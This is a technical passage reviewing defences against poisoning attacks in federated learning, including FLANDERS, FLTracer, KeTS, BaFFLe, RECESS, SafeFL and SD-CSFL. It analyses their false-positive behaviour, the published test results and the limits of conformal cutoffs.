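FLDetector uses one matrix for all clients, which can cause false alerts. Suppose the client with an optimum of 5 takes 20 steps per round instead of 10, so it covers 88% of the gap to its optimum. Its update falls from 4.39 to 3.51 when the global model moves from 0 to 1, but a server that uses 65% in its calculation predicts 3.74. This error recurs whenever the global model moves, even though the client behaves the same way every round.

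Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, argue that FLDetector cannot cope with highly varied data, and propose a filter called FLANDERS. It treats the local models as a time series:

1. The server arranges the local models in a table with one column per client. To save computation, it uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters.
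2. It fits a forecasting model to recent tables. The forecast is A × (previous table) × B, where matrix A captures relations between parameters and matrix B captures relations between clients.
3. It scores each client by the distance between its forecast and actual columns.
4. It keeps a preset number of clients with the lowest scores.

Because of matrix B, a client's forecast depends partly on the other clients. The last step is also a quota.

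Gabrielli and colleagues tested whether honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones by comparing one of each over 50 rounds. Under all four attacks, the honest client's successive models were more informative about each other than the malicious client's were. But false alerts depend on how much predictability varies among honest clients, and a test with only one honest client can't measure that variation.

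An attacker can also exploit the forecast. In a later version of the work, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, the attackers knew which 500 parameters the server used and replaced their own values with forecasts, which could give them lower scores than honest clients. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 65% with FLANDERS and 78% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, it was 10% with FLANDERS and 25% without. When the attackers had to guess the parameters, FLANDERS lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

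### Using history to check suspects

FLTracer compares clients within the round first and uses history only to check some of the suspects. This applies to one of its four features, the one that examines the model's earlier layers. For image models, the procedure works as follows:

1. The server scores how unusual each small image filter in a client's model is, compared with the same filter in the other clients' models.
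2. It compares each client's pattern of scores with the median pattern for the round, layer by layer. A client becomes a suspect if its pattern disagrees in every layer or if the similarity falls in deeper layers. The server flags a client at once if any layer's pattern is almost the reverse of the median.
3. For each client, it measures the change from a reference pattern, which is an average over several earlier rounds.
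4. A Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a changing system from past measurements, predicts this change. The server compares the prediction with the actual value and flags suspects whose deviation looks abnormal.

The first step scores each client relative to the others in the round, so a client's scores can shift between rounds because the server picked different clients, even if the client's own updates are consistent.

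The last step may also clear fewer honest suspects than it should. In the pseudocode, a suspect fails if the prediction error rises with depth and averages above zero. If an honest suspect's errors were random, each condition would hold about half the time. If the conditions were also independent, the suspect would fail about a quarter of the time, even before the server applied its tests for extreme values.

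Zhang and colleagues removed parts of FLTracer to measure what each contributed. These are the results for two backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. In the first, the attackers trained on images with a small added pattern. In the second, they also balanced the backdoor against normal accuracy to make it harder to detect.

| Version | TPR, first attack | FPR, first attack | TPR, second attack | FPR, second attack |
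|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 2.3% | 99% | 6.8% |
| Without the comparison with the past | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 14.7% |
| Without the comparison of patterns within the round | 97% | 11.0% | 93% | 13.9% |

Comparing each client with its own past more than halved the false positive rate for the second attack but nearly tripled it for the first. A check that only clears flagged clients should never add false alerts, so differences between training runs may have affected the figures. Two attacks are too few to show how much the comparison helps in general.

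In the test without attackers, the feature that uses history accounted for at most 1.7 percentage points of FLTracer's 8.0% false positive rate, so the single-round tests alone caused at least 6.3 points. These rejections did not lower average accuracy, which was 84.7% with FLTracer and 84.4% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that updates from clients with extremely unusual data had been making the model slightly worse. Average accuracy does not show how well the model worked for those clients.

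### Trust scores that can only fall

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, give every client a trust score that starts at 1. Each time a client returns an update, the server compares it with the client's previous one and calculates

d = (1 − cosine similarity) + distance between the two updates

The server then subtracts βd from the trust score, where β is 0.1 in the experiments. If the cosine similarity is negative, the score drops to zero and the server never selects the client again. In each round, the server looks for gaps in the distribution of trust scores and averages only the updates from clients above the highest gap.

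Since d is never negative, an honest client cannot regain trust. A client with an average d of 0.2 loses 0.02 from its trust score per round and reaches zero after 50 rounds. If its updates are noisier and d averages 0.4, it reaches zero after 25. The final step also compares clients with each other, so an honest client with noisy updates can fall into the rejected group before its score reaches zero.

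Late in training, when the model fits the clients' data well, honest updates may be mostly noise. Two independent noise vectors have a negative cosine similarity half the time, so the server could expel honest clients within a few rounds. The method may work better when clients' data differ, because a lasting offset in each client's updates would help to prevent this by keeping them pointing the same way.

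The experiments may have stopped too early to show the problem. After 50 rounds on handwritten digits, plain averaging reached only 83.8% accuracy, while Karimireddy and colleagues reached 98.8% on the same dataset. The model was probably still improving steadily, which makes successive updates similar.

Over those 50 rounds, the method's accuracy with no attack was 83.7%, almost the same as with plain averaging. With 20% of clients malicious, its accuracy stayed above 82% under all six attacks. Gangwal and colleagues do not report TPR or FPR, but the result without an attack suggests that false alerts did little harm in those rounds.

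### Deciding whether to filter at all

Most filters run in every round, even though most rounds may have no attacker. CustodianFL, which Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) present in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, first checks whether filtering seems necessary:

1. The server calculates the cosine similarity of each local model to the last global model and to the same client's previous model. If every similarity is above a limit, it accepts all the clients.
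2. If any similarity is below the limit, the server runs the distance filter described earlier, with its cutoff at λ standard deviations above the mean distance.

λ is usually 3, but Han and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best in tests with 40% of clients malicious, and they used that value in most later experiments. If every client is honest and the distances follow a normal curve, a λ of 0.5 flags about 31% of them. Attackers far from the global model raise the mean and standard deviation of the distances, so the filter flags fewer honest clients. In one test where attackers sent random models, the filter removed every malicious model and no honest ones.

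The first stage can prevent most of these false alerts. In tests with four attackers among ten clients and a similarity limit of 0.5, it was correct in at least 93% of rounds. If it triggered the filter in 7% of rounds without attackers, the overall FPR in those rounds would be about 2% instead of 31%.

A single client can trigger the filter for everyone, so false triggers are more common in rounds with more clients. If each honest client had a 1% chance of falling below the limit, the filter would run in about 10% of rounds with ten clients and 63% of rounds with 100.

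In practice, the chance may be much lower. A local model starts as a copy of the global model, so the two usually remain similar. To bring their cosine similarity down to 0.5, a client has to move the model by at least 87% of the global model's length. CustodianFL normally measures just one layer, but the same calculation applies. Honest clients will rarely move their models that far late in training, but a careful attacker can also stay within the limit.

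To handle attackers who adapt to the defence, Han and colleagues replace both references with an estimate that Multi-Krum makes from the current round, so this version no longer uses a client's past.

### Conflicting test results

The published results for these detectors vary widely:

| Detector and test | Tested by | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTracer, untargeted attacks | Its designers | 95.2% | 2.95% |
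| FLTracer, backdoors | Its designers | 99.1% | 2.29% |
| FLTracer, no attack | Its designers | – | 8.0% |
| FLANDERS, three of four attacks | Its designers | 100% | 0% |
| FLANDERS, fourth attack | Its designers | 13% to 100% | 0% to 22% |
| FLDetector, the same four attacks | FLANDERS's designers | 18% to 22% | about 20% |
| FLDetector, CIFAR-10, no attack | SafeFL's designers | – | 35% |

The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and TPR that Gabrielli and colleagues report for tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. FLDetector caught about four attackers and flagged about 16 honest clients, which is no better than picking 20 clients at random.

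Precision equals TPR in all of these tests. This happens when a detector flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers, so the experimenters apparently gave both detectors the true number of attackers. But they present FLANDERS as working without this number. If the server kept the same number when nobody attacked, FLANDERS would flag 20% of honest clients.

The choice of attackers also put FLDetector at a disadvantage. Gabrielli and colleagues picked new attackers at random in every round, so a client could be malicious in one round and honest in the next. FLDetector averages its scores over several rounds, which works better if the same clients attack throughout. Under random switching, an honest client may still have a high score from an earlier attack, while a new attacker's earlier honest rounds lower its score.

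That cannot explain the 35% in the SafeFL comparison, where nobody attacked. Using one matrix for all clients may have contributed, but the figure comes from the table by Dou and colleagues that contains several errors. Teams promoting a competing method reported both poor results for FLDetector, and the designers of FLTracer and FLANDERS reported the good results for their own methods.

FLTracer's FPR of 2.95% is also weak evidence that comparing clients with their own past helps. The untargeted attacks began in the first round, so the attackers had no honest past to deviate from. The backdoor tests are more relevant because those attacks mostly began after the model had largely finished learning. On CIFAR-10, the average client had taken part in about 20 rounds by then. These conditions were nearly ideal for the detector because honest clients' data stayed fixed and attackers changed abruptly.

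### Clients without a useful past

These methods work best if honest clients are stable and attackers are not. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption, and Gangwal and colleagues expect honest updates to remain consistent. The assumption is implicit in *GShield*, which learns a baseline of normal behaviour in an initial round and checks later updates against it.

A real change in a client's data breaks this assumption, and a change in its training can too. If the client with an optimum of 5 takes 20 steps one night instead of 10, it sends 4.39 instead of 3.26, even though its data haven't changed.

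The server also needs enough earlier updates from each client. FLTracer collects three rounds of updates to set up its predictions. If the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, a client needs about 30 rounds on average to take part three times. As tested, FLANDERS needs a client to have taken part in the previous round, and only about one in ten clients would have done so.

When a client has no recent history, FLANDERS scores it by the distance between its local model and the global model instead of by forecast error, then ranks both kinds of score together. If honest updates have a length of 1 and a typical forecast error is 0.2, honest newcomers score five times as high as honest returning clients, so a quota would reject the newcomers first. The problem did not arise in the main experiments because all 100 clients took part in every round. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that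 FLANDERS suits federations of tens to hundreds of clients better than large networks of devices. On a phone network without client identifiers, the server could not build a history for each client.

Comparing clients with their own past can miss attackers who are malicious from the start, because their past updates are malicious too. A client that always trains on the same false labels can send consistent updates, so the method of Gangwal and colleagues treats it as honest. They suggest adding a rule such as the median or trimmed mean, but such a rule would again discard honest clients' values.

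When a backdoor attack starts in the first round, Zhang and colleagues skip the comparison with the past and treat every suspect as malicious. In their test, the backdoor worked only 14% of the time and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. But the detector then can't use past updates to clear an honest client that was flagged because its data is unusual.

A method that flags changes in a client's behaviour can also expel a client that returns to honest training. When attackers in one experiment switched to normal training, the method of Gangwal and colleagues detected the change and expelled them. This counts as a success in the experiment, but the method would also expel a hospital that had just removed an attacker from its system.

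### Baselines that adapt and baselines that do not

A server that keeps a fixed baseline for each client will flag an honest client indefinitely after a lasting change, but an attacker can gradually move a baseline that follows the client.

Suppose a client's normal update is 0 and the server flags any update more than 0.5 from the baseline. An adaptive baseline moves 10% of the way towards the client's latest update after each round. One client, honest or malicious, jumps to an update of 2 and stays there. Another is an attacker whose update rises by 0.05 per round until it reaches 2. Ignoring noise, the results are:

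| Baseline | Client that jumps to 2 | Attacker that rises slowly to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Flagged in every round | Flagged from round 11 |
| Follows every update | Flagged for 14 rounds, then accepted | Never flagged |
| Follows only accepted updates | Flagged in every round | Never flagged |

The slow attacker reaches its goal after 40 rounds. A server could catch it sooner by making the baseline adapt more slowly, but would also flag honest clients whose data change at the same speed.

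FLTracer updates its estimate of a client's data only after classifying the client as honest, as in the last row. FLANDERS similarly replaces flagged models in its records with older ones or with the global model. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that otherwise a second poisoned model might look normal because it resembles the first. The same precaution can keep the server's records out of date when an honest client's data change permanently.

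## Detectors that test what an update does, and thresholds set from data

Two updates can be numerically far apart and still produce models that make nearly the same predictions. Some detectors therefore judge an update by its effects rather than its position, either by running the resulting model on data or by observing how the client responds to a test.

### Letting clients check the global model

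Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, rely on the clients' own data to find backdoors. Each round works as follows:

1. The server averages the updates as usual, then sends the new global model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients.
2. Each of these validators runs all the models on its own data. For every class, it measures how many examples each model wrongly takes out of that class and how many it wrongly puts in.
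3. The validator calculates how these error rates change from one model to the next. It uses the local outlier factor to compare the latest change with earlier ones, and votes against the new model if the change is unusual.
4. If enough validators vote against the model, usually five, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

The server never examines individual updates, so this method works with secure aggregation. A validator doesn't need examples of the backdoor, because planting a backdoor tends to also change the error rates of ordinary classes.

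In the main tests, ten clients trained in each round and the model had already stabilised. A single attacker tried to replace the global model in three of the last 31 rounds, and each test had five runs. With 20 past changes for comparison, the validators caught every attack. On CIFAR-10 they rejected 2.1% to 4.3% of clean models, depending on how the data were divided and whether the server also voted. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, they rejected none. Each percentage comes from about 140 clean rounds, so 2.1% is about three rounds.

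When only the server checked the model, using a small share of the data, it rejected 11% to 19% of clean CIFAR-10 models. Voting helps because a false rejection requires several validators to be wrong at once. If each of ten validators wrongly rejected 20% of clean models, and their errors were independent, at least five would reject the same clean model in only 3.3% of rounds.

These rates are per round, not per client, so they are not comparable with the false positive rates of other detectors. Rejecting a model discards all ten updates, including nine honest ones if one came from an attacker. Including these losses, the server discarded about 11% to 13% of all honest updates in the CIFAR-10 tests. If 0.1% of clients were malicious, about 1% of rounds would contain an attacker. At a false rejection rate of 2.9%, about a quarter of rejected rounds would be poisoned, but only 2.6% of discarded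 updates would be malicious.

An honest client can still cause a rejection if its data conflict with the validators' data. In the earlier bank example, a model that has learned the new kind of fraud makes more errors at banks that still label such transfers as harmless, and those banks may vote against it. Averaging gives some protection because one honest update has only a tenth of the weight, but several changed banks in the same round could shift the error rates enough to cause a rejection. Andreina and colleagues also warn of false alerts early in training, when honest updates still change the error rates sharply. In their test of early training, they switched the defence on only after about 500 rounds.

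### Sending each client a test

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, set out specifically to avoid flagging benign outliers. They argue that an honest client always pulls the model towards its own data, however unusual those data are, while an attacker who calculates its update from other clients' updates changes direction erratically. Their method, RECESS, needs no data on the server:

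1. The server takes a client's last update, shortens or lengthens it to a length of 1, and adds a little noise to a tenth of its values.
2. It sends the result back to that client as if it were the round's average update. The client applies it, trains as usual and returns a new update.
3. The server calculates the client's abnormality, which is −(cosine similarity between the test and the response) / (length of the response).
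4. It multiplies the abnormality by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the client's trust score, which starts at 1. At zero, the server labels the client malicious and stops using its updates. Trust can rise again only after a period of good behaviour, such as ten rounds in a row.

Suppose an honest client's updates are at right angles to everyone else's. If its response has a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the test, its abnormality is −0.9 and it loses no trust. A median-based test might flag the same client every round.

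But the formula penalises short responses that point slightly the wrong way. Late in training, an honest client's update may be short and consist mostly of noise. If its length is 0.01 and its cosine similarity to the test is −0.05, its abnormality is 5 and the client loses half its initial trust. Two such responses would exclude the client. Because the formula divides by length, an attacker can lose less trust by sending a longer update. With a cosine similarity of −0.5, a response of length 1 reduces trust by 0.05, but one of length 10 reduces it by only 0.005. Yan and colleagues intended longer updates to count as more abnormal, but the formula does this only when the cosine similarity is positive.

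A client that the model already fits well is also at risk of a false alert. In the one-parameter example, suppose its optimum is 0.3 units away. If the test moves its copy of the model 0.5 units in that direction, the copy overshoots, and the client's honest response points back. A client whose optimum is 5 units away would keep going in the same direction. RECESS may therefore protect some unusual clients from false alerts better than ordinary ones.

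Yan and colleagues do not report a false positive rate in their main results. They plot the abnormality scores from one round and the trust scores over time, but otherwise judge RECESS by the accuracy of the final model. By default, 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives the accuracy without attackers and under the most damaging of five attacks, each run with and without knowledge of the honest updates:

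| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | FEMNIST, no attack | FEMNIST, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.1% | – | 82.4% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 66.1% | 22.8% | 82.2% | 57.2% |
| DnC | 64.1% | 46.1% | 82.0% | 6.9% |
| FLTrust | 63.4% | 46.4% | 82.4% | 68.5% |
| RECESS | 65.5% | 60.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

RECESS withstood the attacks far better than the other rules and lost little accuracy when there were no attackers. The trimmed mean also lost almost no accuracy without attackers, even though it discards honest values every round, so high accuracy doesn't show that RECESS rejected few honest clients.

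An attacker who recognises the test can behave honestly until the test ends. When the server tested clients rarely, such an attacker cut accuracy on FEMNIST to 35%. Testing 20 times as often restored accuracy to 80%, but more tests also give the server more chances to misjudge an honest client. The method needs clients that return after their first update, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

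### Measuring error on synthetic data

SafeFL, the method that Dou and colleagues propose, runs every local model on a small synthetic dataset. FLTrust needs real data that resemble the clients' data, but SafeFL reconstructs its test data from the way the global model changed early in training:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the local models with a clustering algorithm called K-means. It averages only the largest group and stores each resulting global model.
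2. It creates 100 artificial examples, initially without useful content. It trains a stored model on them for 15 steps and compares the result with the global model from 15 rounds later.
3. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce the difference, and repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times with different stored models.
4. In every later round, it measures each local model's loss on the finished examples. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce.

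The median variant, described earlier, then flags the half of clients with the highest losses. The clustering variant groups the losses and keeps the largest cluster, so the number of clients it rejects can vary.

In tests where 30% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round, the clustering variant flagged 0% to 9% of honest clients across six attacks and five datasets, once the paper's swapped columns are corrected. With no attackers, it flagged at most 2%. These figures are uncertain because of the errors in that comparison, and the results also depend heavily on the choice of clustering algorithm. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, SafeFL classified every client correctly, but its detection accuracy fell to 79% when another algorithm replaced K-means in the first step, and to 70% when a different algorithm clustered the losses.

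The synthetic examples must give honest models similar losses, even if they don't look like real images. A hospital that mainly treats a rare disease may send a model that does badly on examples reconstructed from the majority's training. The first step can make this worse, because k-means divides the clients into a preset number of groups even when all are honest, and the server includes only the largest group in the stored models. If the hospital is in a smaller group, the examples reflect training that excluded it.

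The server also creates the examples only once. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it used examples derived from the first 25 rounds to judge clients up to round 1,500. If the correct labels change, a client that has learned the new labels will have a higher loss than one that still uses the old ones.

### A cutoff with a known false positive rate

Testing behaviour gives the server a more relevant score, but the server still has to choose a cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, such as the 2.5 used for the median-based score, the false positive rate depends on how the scores of honest updates are distributed. Split-conformal calibration instead sets the cutoff from a separate set of honest updates' scores, which controls the false positive rate whatever the shape of their distribution.

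Suppose the server has n calibration scores from updates it knows to be honest, and higher scores are more suspicious. A new honest client then sends an update. The calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order. For example, independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted. Let the cutoff be the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score exceeds it only if it takes one of the places from k + 1 to n + 1. There are n + 1 − k such places, so

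probability of a false alert = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

The server keeps this probability at or below a chosen limit α by setting k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Ties can only lower the probability, because the server flags only scores strictly above the cutoff.

With 99 calibration scores and an α of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the server uses the 95th smallest score as its cutoff. The server flags the new honest client only if its score ranks 96th to 100th among all 100, which has a probability of 5%.

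The server needs at least 19 honest scores for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, k is larger than n and no calibration score is high enough to serve as the cutoff.

The 5% false positive rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a cutoff set from one sample of 99 scores, the actual rate may be somewhat higher or lower. If the scores are independent, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be surprising. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

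### SD-CSFL

*SD-CSFL*, a paper by Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues for the 2026 WACV computer vision conference, uses conformal prediction to justify a filter for local models. The server first creates images of each class with Stable Diffusion. The images are deliberately unrealistic, with bold brushstrokes and exaggerated effects, because the researchers expect these features to make malicious models stand out.

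The server runs every local model on the images and calculates the average entropy of each model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one class and about 2.3 if it considers all ten equally likely. The server then sorts the clients by average entropy, keeps those in a middle band and flags those above or below it. A setting δ, which the paper calls the false-positive budget, determines the width of the band. All the main experiments use a δ of 0.60, so the server keeps clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

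This rule differs from the split-conformal rule because the server takes the percentiles from the same scores it is judging. The synthetic images are used only to test the updates and provide no scores from honest clients for comparison. In effect, the rule flags a roughly fixed share of clients in every round. With 30 clients and a δ of 0.60, it flags about 18, even if all 30 are honest.

Alharbi and colleagues claim that the false positive rate cannot exceed δ if honest clients are roughly exchangeable, but attackers can push it above δ. A limit of 60% would be of little use even if it held. Suppose 12 of the 30 clients are malicious and their scores all fall in the middle of the range. The rule keeps those 12 and flags all 18 honest clients, a false positive rate of 100%. This can happen even if the honest clients are perfectly exchangeable with each other, because the attackers' scores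 help set the cutoffs.

The paper reports the following results for CIFAR-10 with 30 clients, 40% of them malicious:

| δ | TPR, moderately differing data | FPR, moderately differing data | TPR, strongly differing data | FPR, strongly differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 8% | 56% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 17% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 31% |

The rule as described could not have produced the figures for moderately differing data. At a δ of 0.60, it flags about 18 clients. If these include all 12 attackers, the other six are honest, so the FPR is 33%, not the reported 17%. At a δ of 0.25, it flags about eight clients, so it can catch at most 67% of the attackers, not the reported 75%. Either the experimenters used a different rule or the figures are wrong.

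Alharbi and colleagues also tested a cutoff based on the median and standard deviation. When clients' data differed moderately, its best version had a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 6%. They prefer the percentile rule because it has a higher F1 score, but they calculated that score with 40% of clients malicious. If the TPR and FPR stayed the same with 1% malicious, precision would be about 14% for the median-based cutoff and 6% for the percentile rule. The percentile rule's precision would probably be even lower, since it flags a fixed share of clients and almost all of those flagged would be honest.

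Alharbi and colleagues report that SD-CSFL protected the final model, reducing the success of backdoors by up to 80% and keeping accuracy higher than competing defences did, on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 525 bird species.

A false alert may have lasting effects, though. In the basic version, the server doesn't send a flagged client the next global model, so the client continues from its old local model. Its predictions may then move further from the other clients', making another flag more likely. Another version sends flagged clients a slightly noisy copy of the global model, which helps honest clients keep up.

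### When exchangeability fails

A server could calibrate SD-CSFL's entropy score properly with scores from clients it knows to be honest. The 5% limit would then depend on whether those clients are comparable with the new client. Even strange-looking synthetic images would not in themselves invalidate the limit, because the server would test every model on the same images.

The limit would fail if the server also replaced the calibration clients with simulated ones, using scores from models it trained on generated images. These models would probably be more certain about the generated images than real clients' models are. Suppose the simulated clients' scores average 0.30 and the real honest clients' scores average 0.35, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cutoff that flags 5% of simulated clients then flags 26% of real honest ones.

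Drift has the same effect. If a change in the clients' data after calibration raises honest scores by two standard deviations, a 5% cutoff flags 64% of honest clients. Recalibrating on recent scores can fix this when all clients change together, but it doesn't help a client that changes first. It also requires the server to know which recent updates were honest. If ten of the 99 calibration scores came from attackers and were the highest, the cutoff, which is the 95th smallest score, would be an attacker's, and other attackers could stay below it.

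Even when exchangeability holds, clients with unusual data can be flagged far more often than others. The calculation treats the new client as a random draw from all honest clients, so it limits only the average FPR. Suppose 5% of honest clients have unusual data. A filter could flag 62% of them and 2% of everyone else and still have an overall FPR of 5%. It could even flag every unusual client and nobody else. With an entropy score, this could happen to clients that hold only a few classes, since their models may be very uncertain about classes they have never seen.

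The server could calibrate separately for each group, such as hospitals with the same type of scanner. At a limit of 5%, it would need at least 19 honest scores from every group, which is impossible for a group of three hospitals. It would also have to know which group each client belongs to. If clients reported this themselves, an attacker could claim to be in the group with the highest cutoff.

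### Why a limit on false alerts does not guarantee precision

Even a valid limit on the FPR doesn't show how many attackers the filter catches. A server that ignored the updates and flagged 5% of clients at random would meet a 5% limit exactly.

Limiting the false positive rate does not limit the share of alerts that are false, because that share also depends on the fraction of clients that are malicious. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and a filter catches all of them with a false positive rate of 5%, about 98% of its alerts are still false (a precision of about 2%).

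For half the alerts to be correct at that base rate, the server would need an FPR of about 0.1%, and therefore at least 999 honest calibration scores. With exactly 999, the cutoff is the highest score, so a single malicious score could set it. If the scores came from 999 unchecked clients, there would be a 63% chance that at least one client was an attacker.
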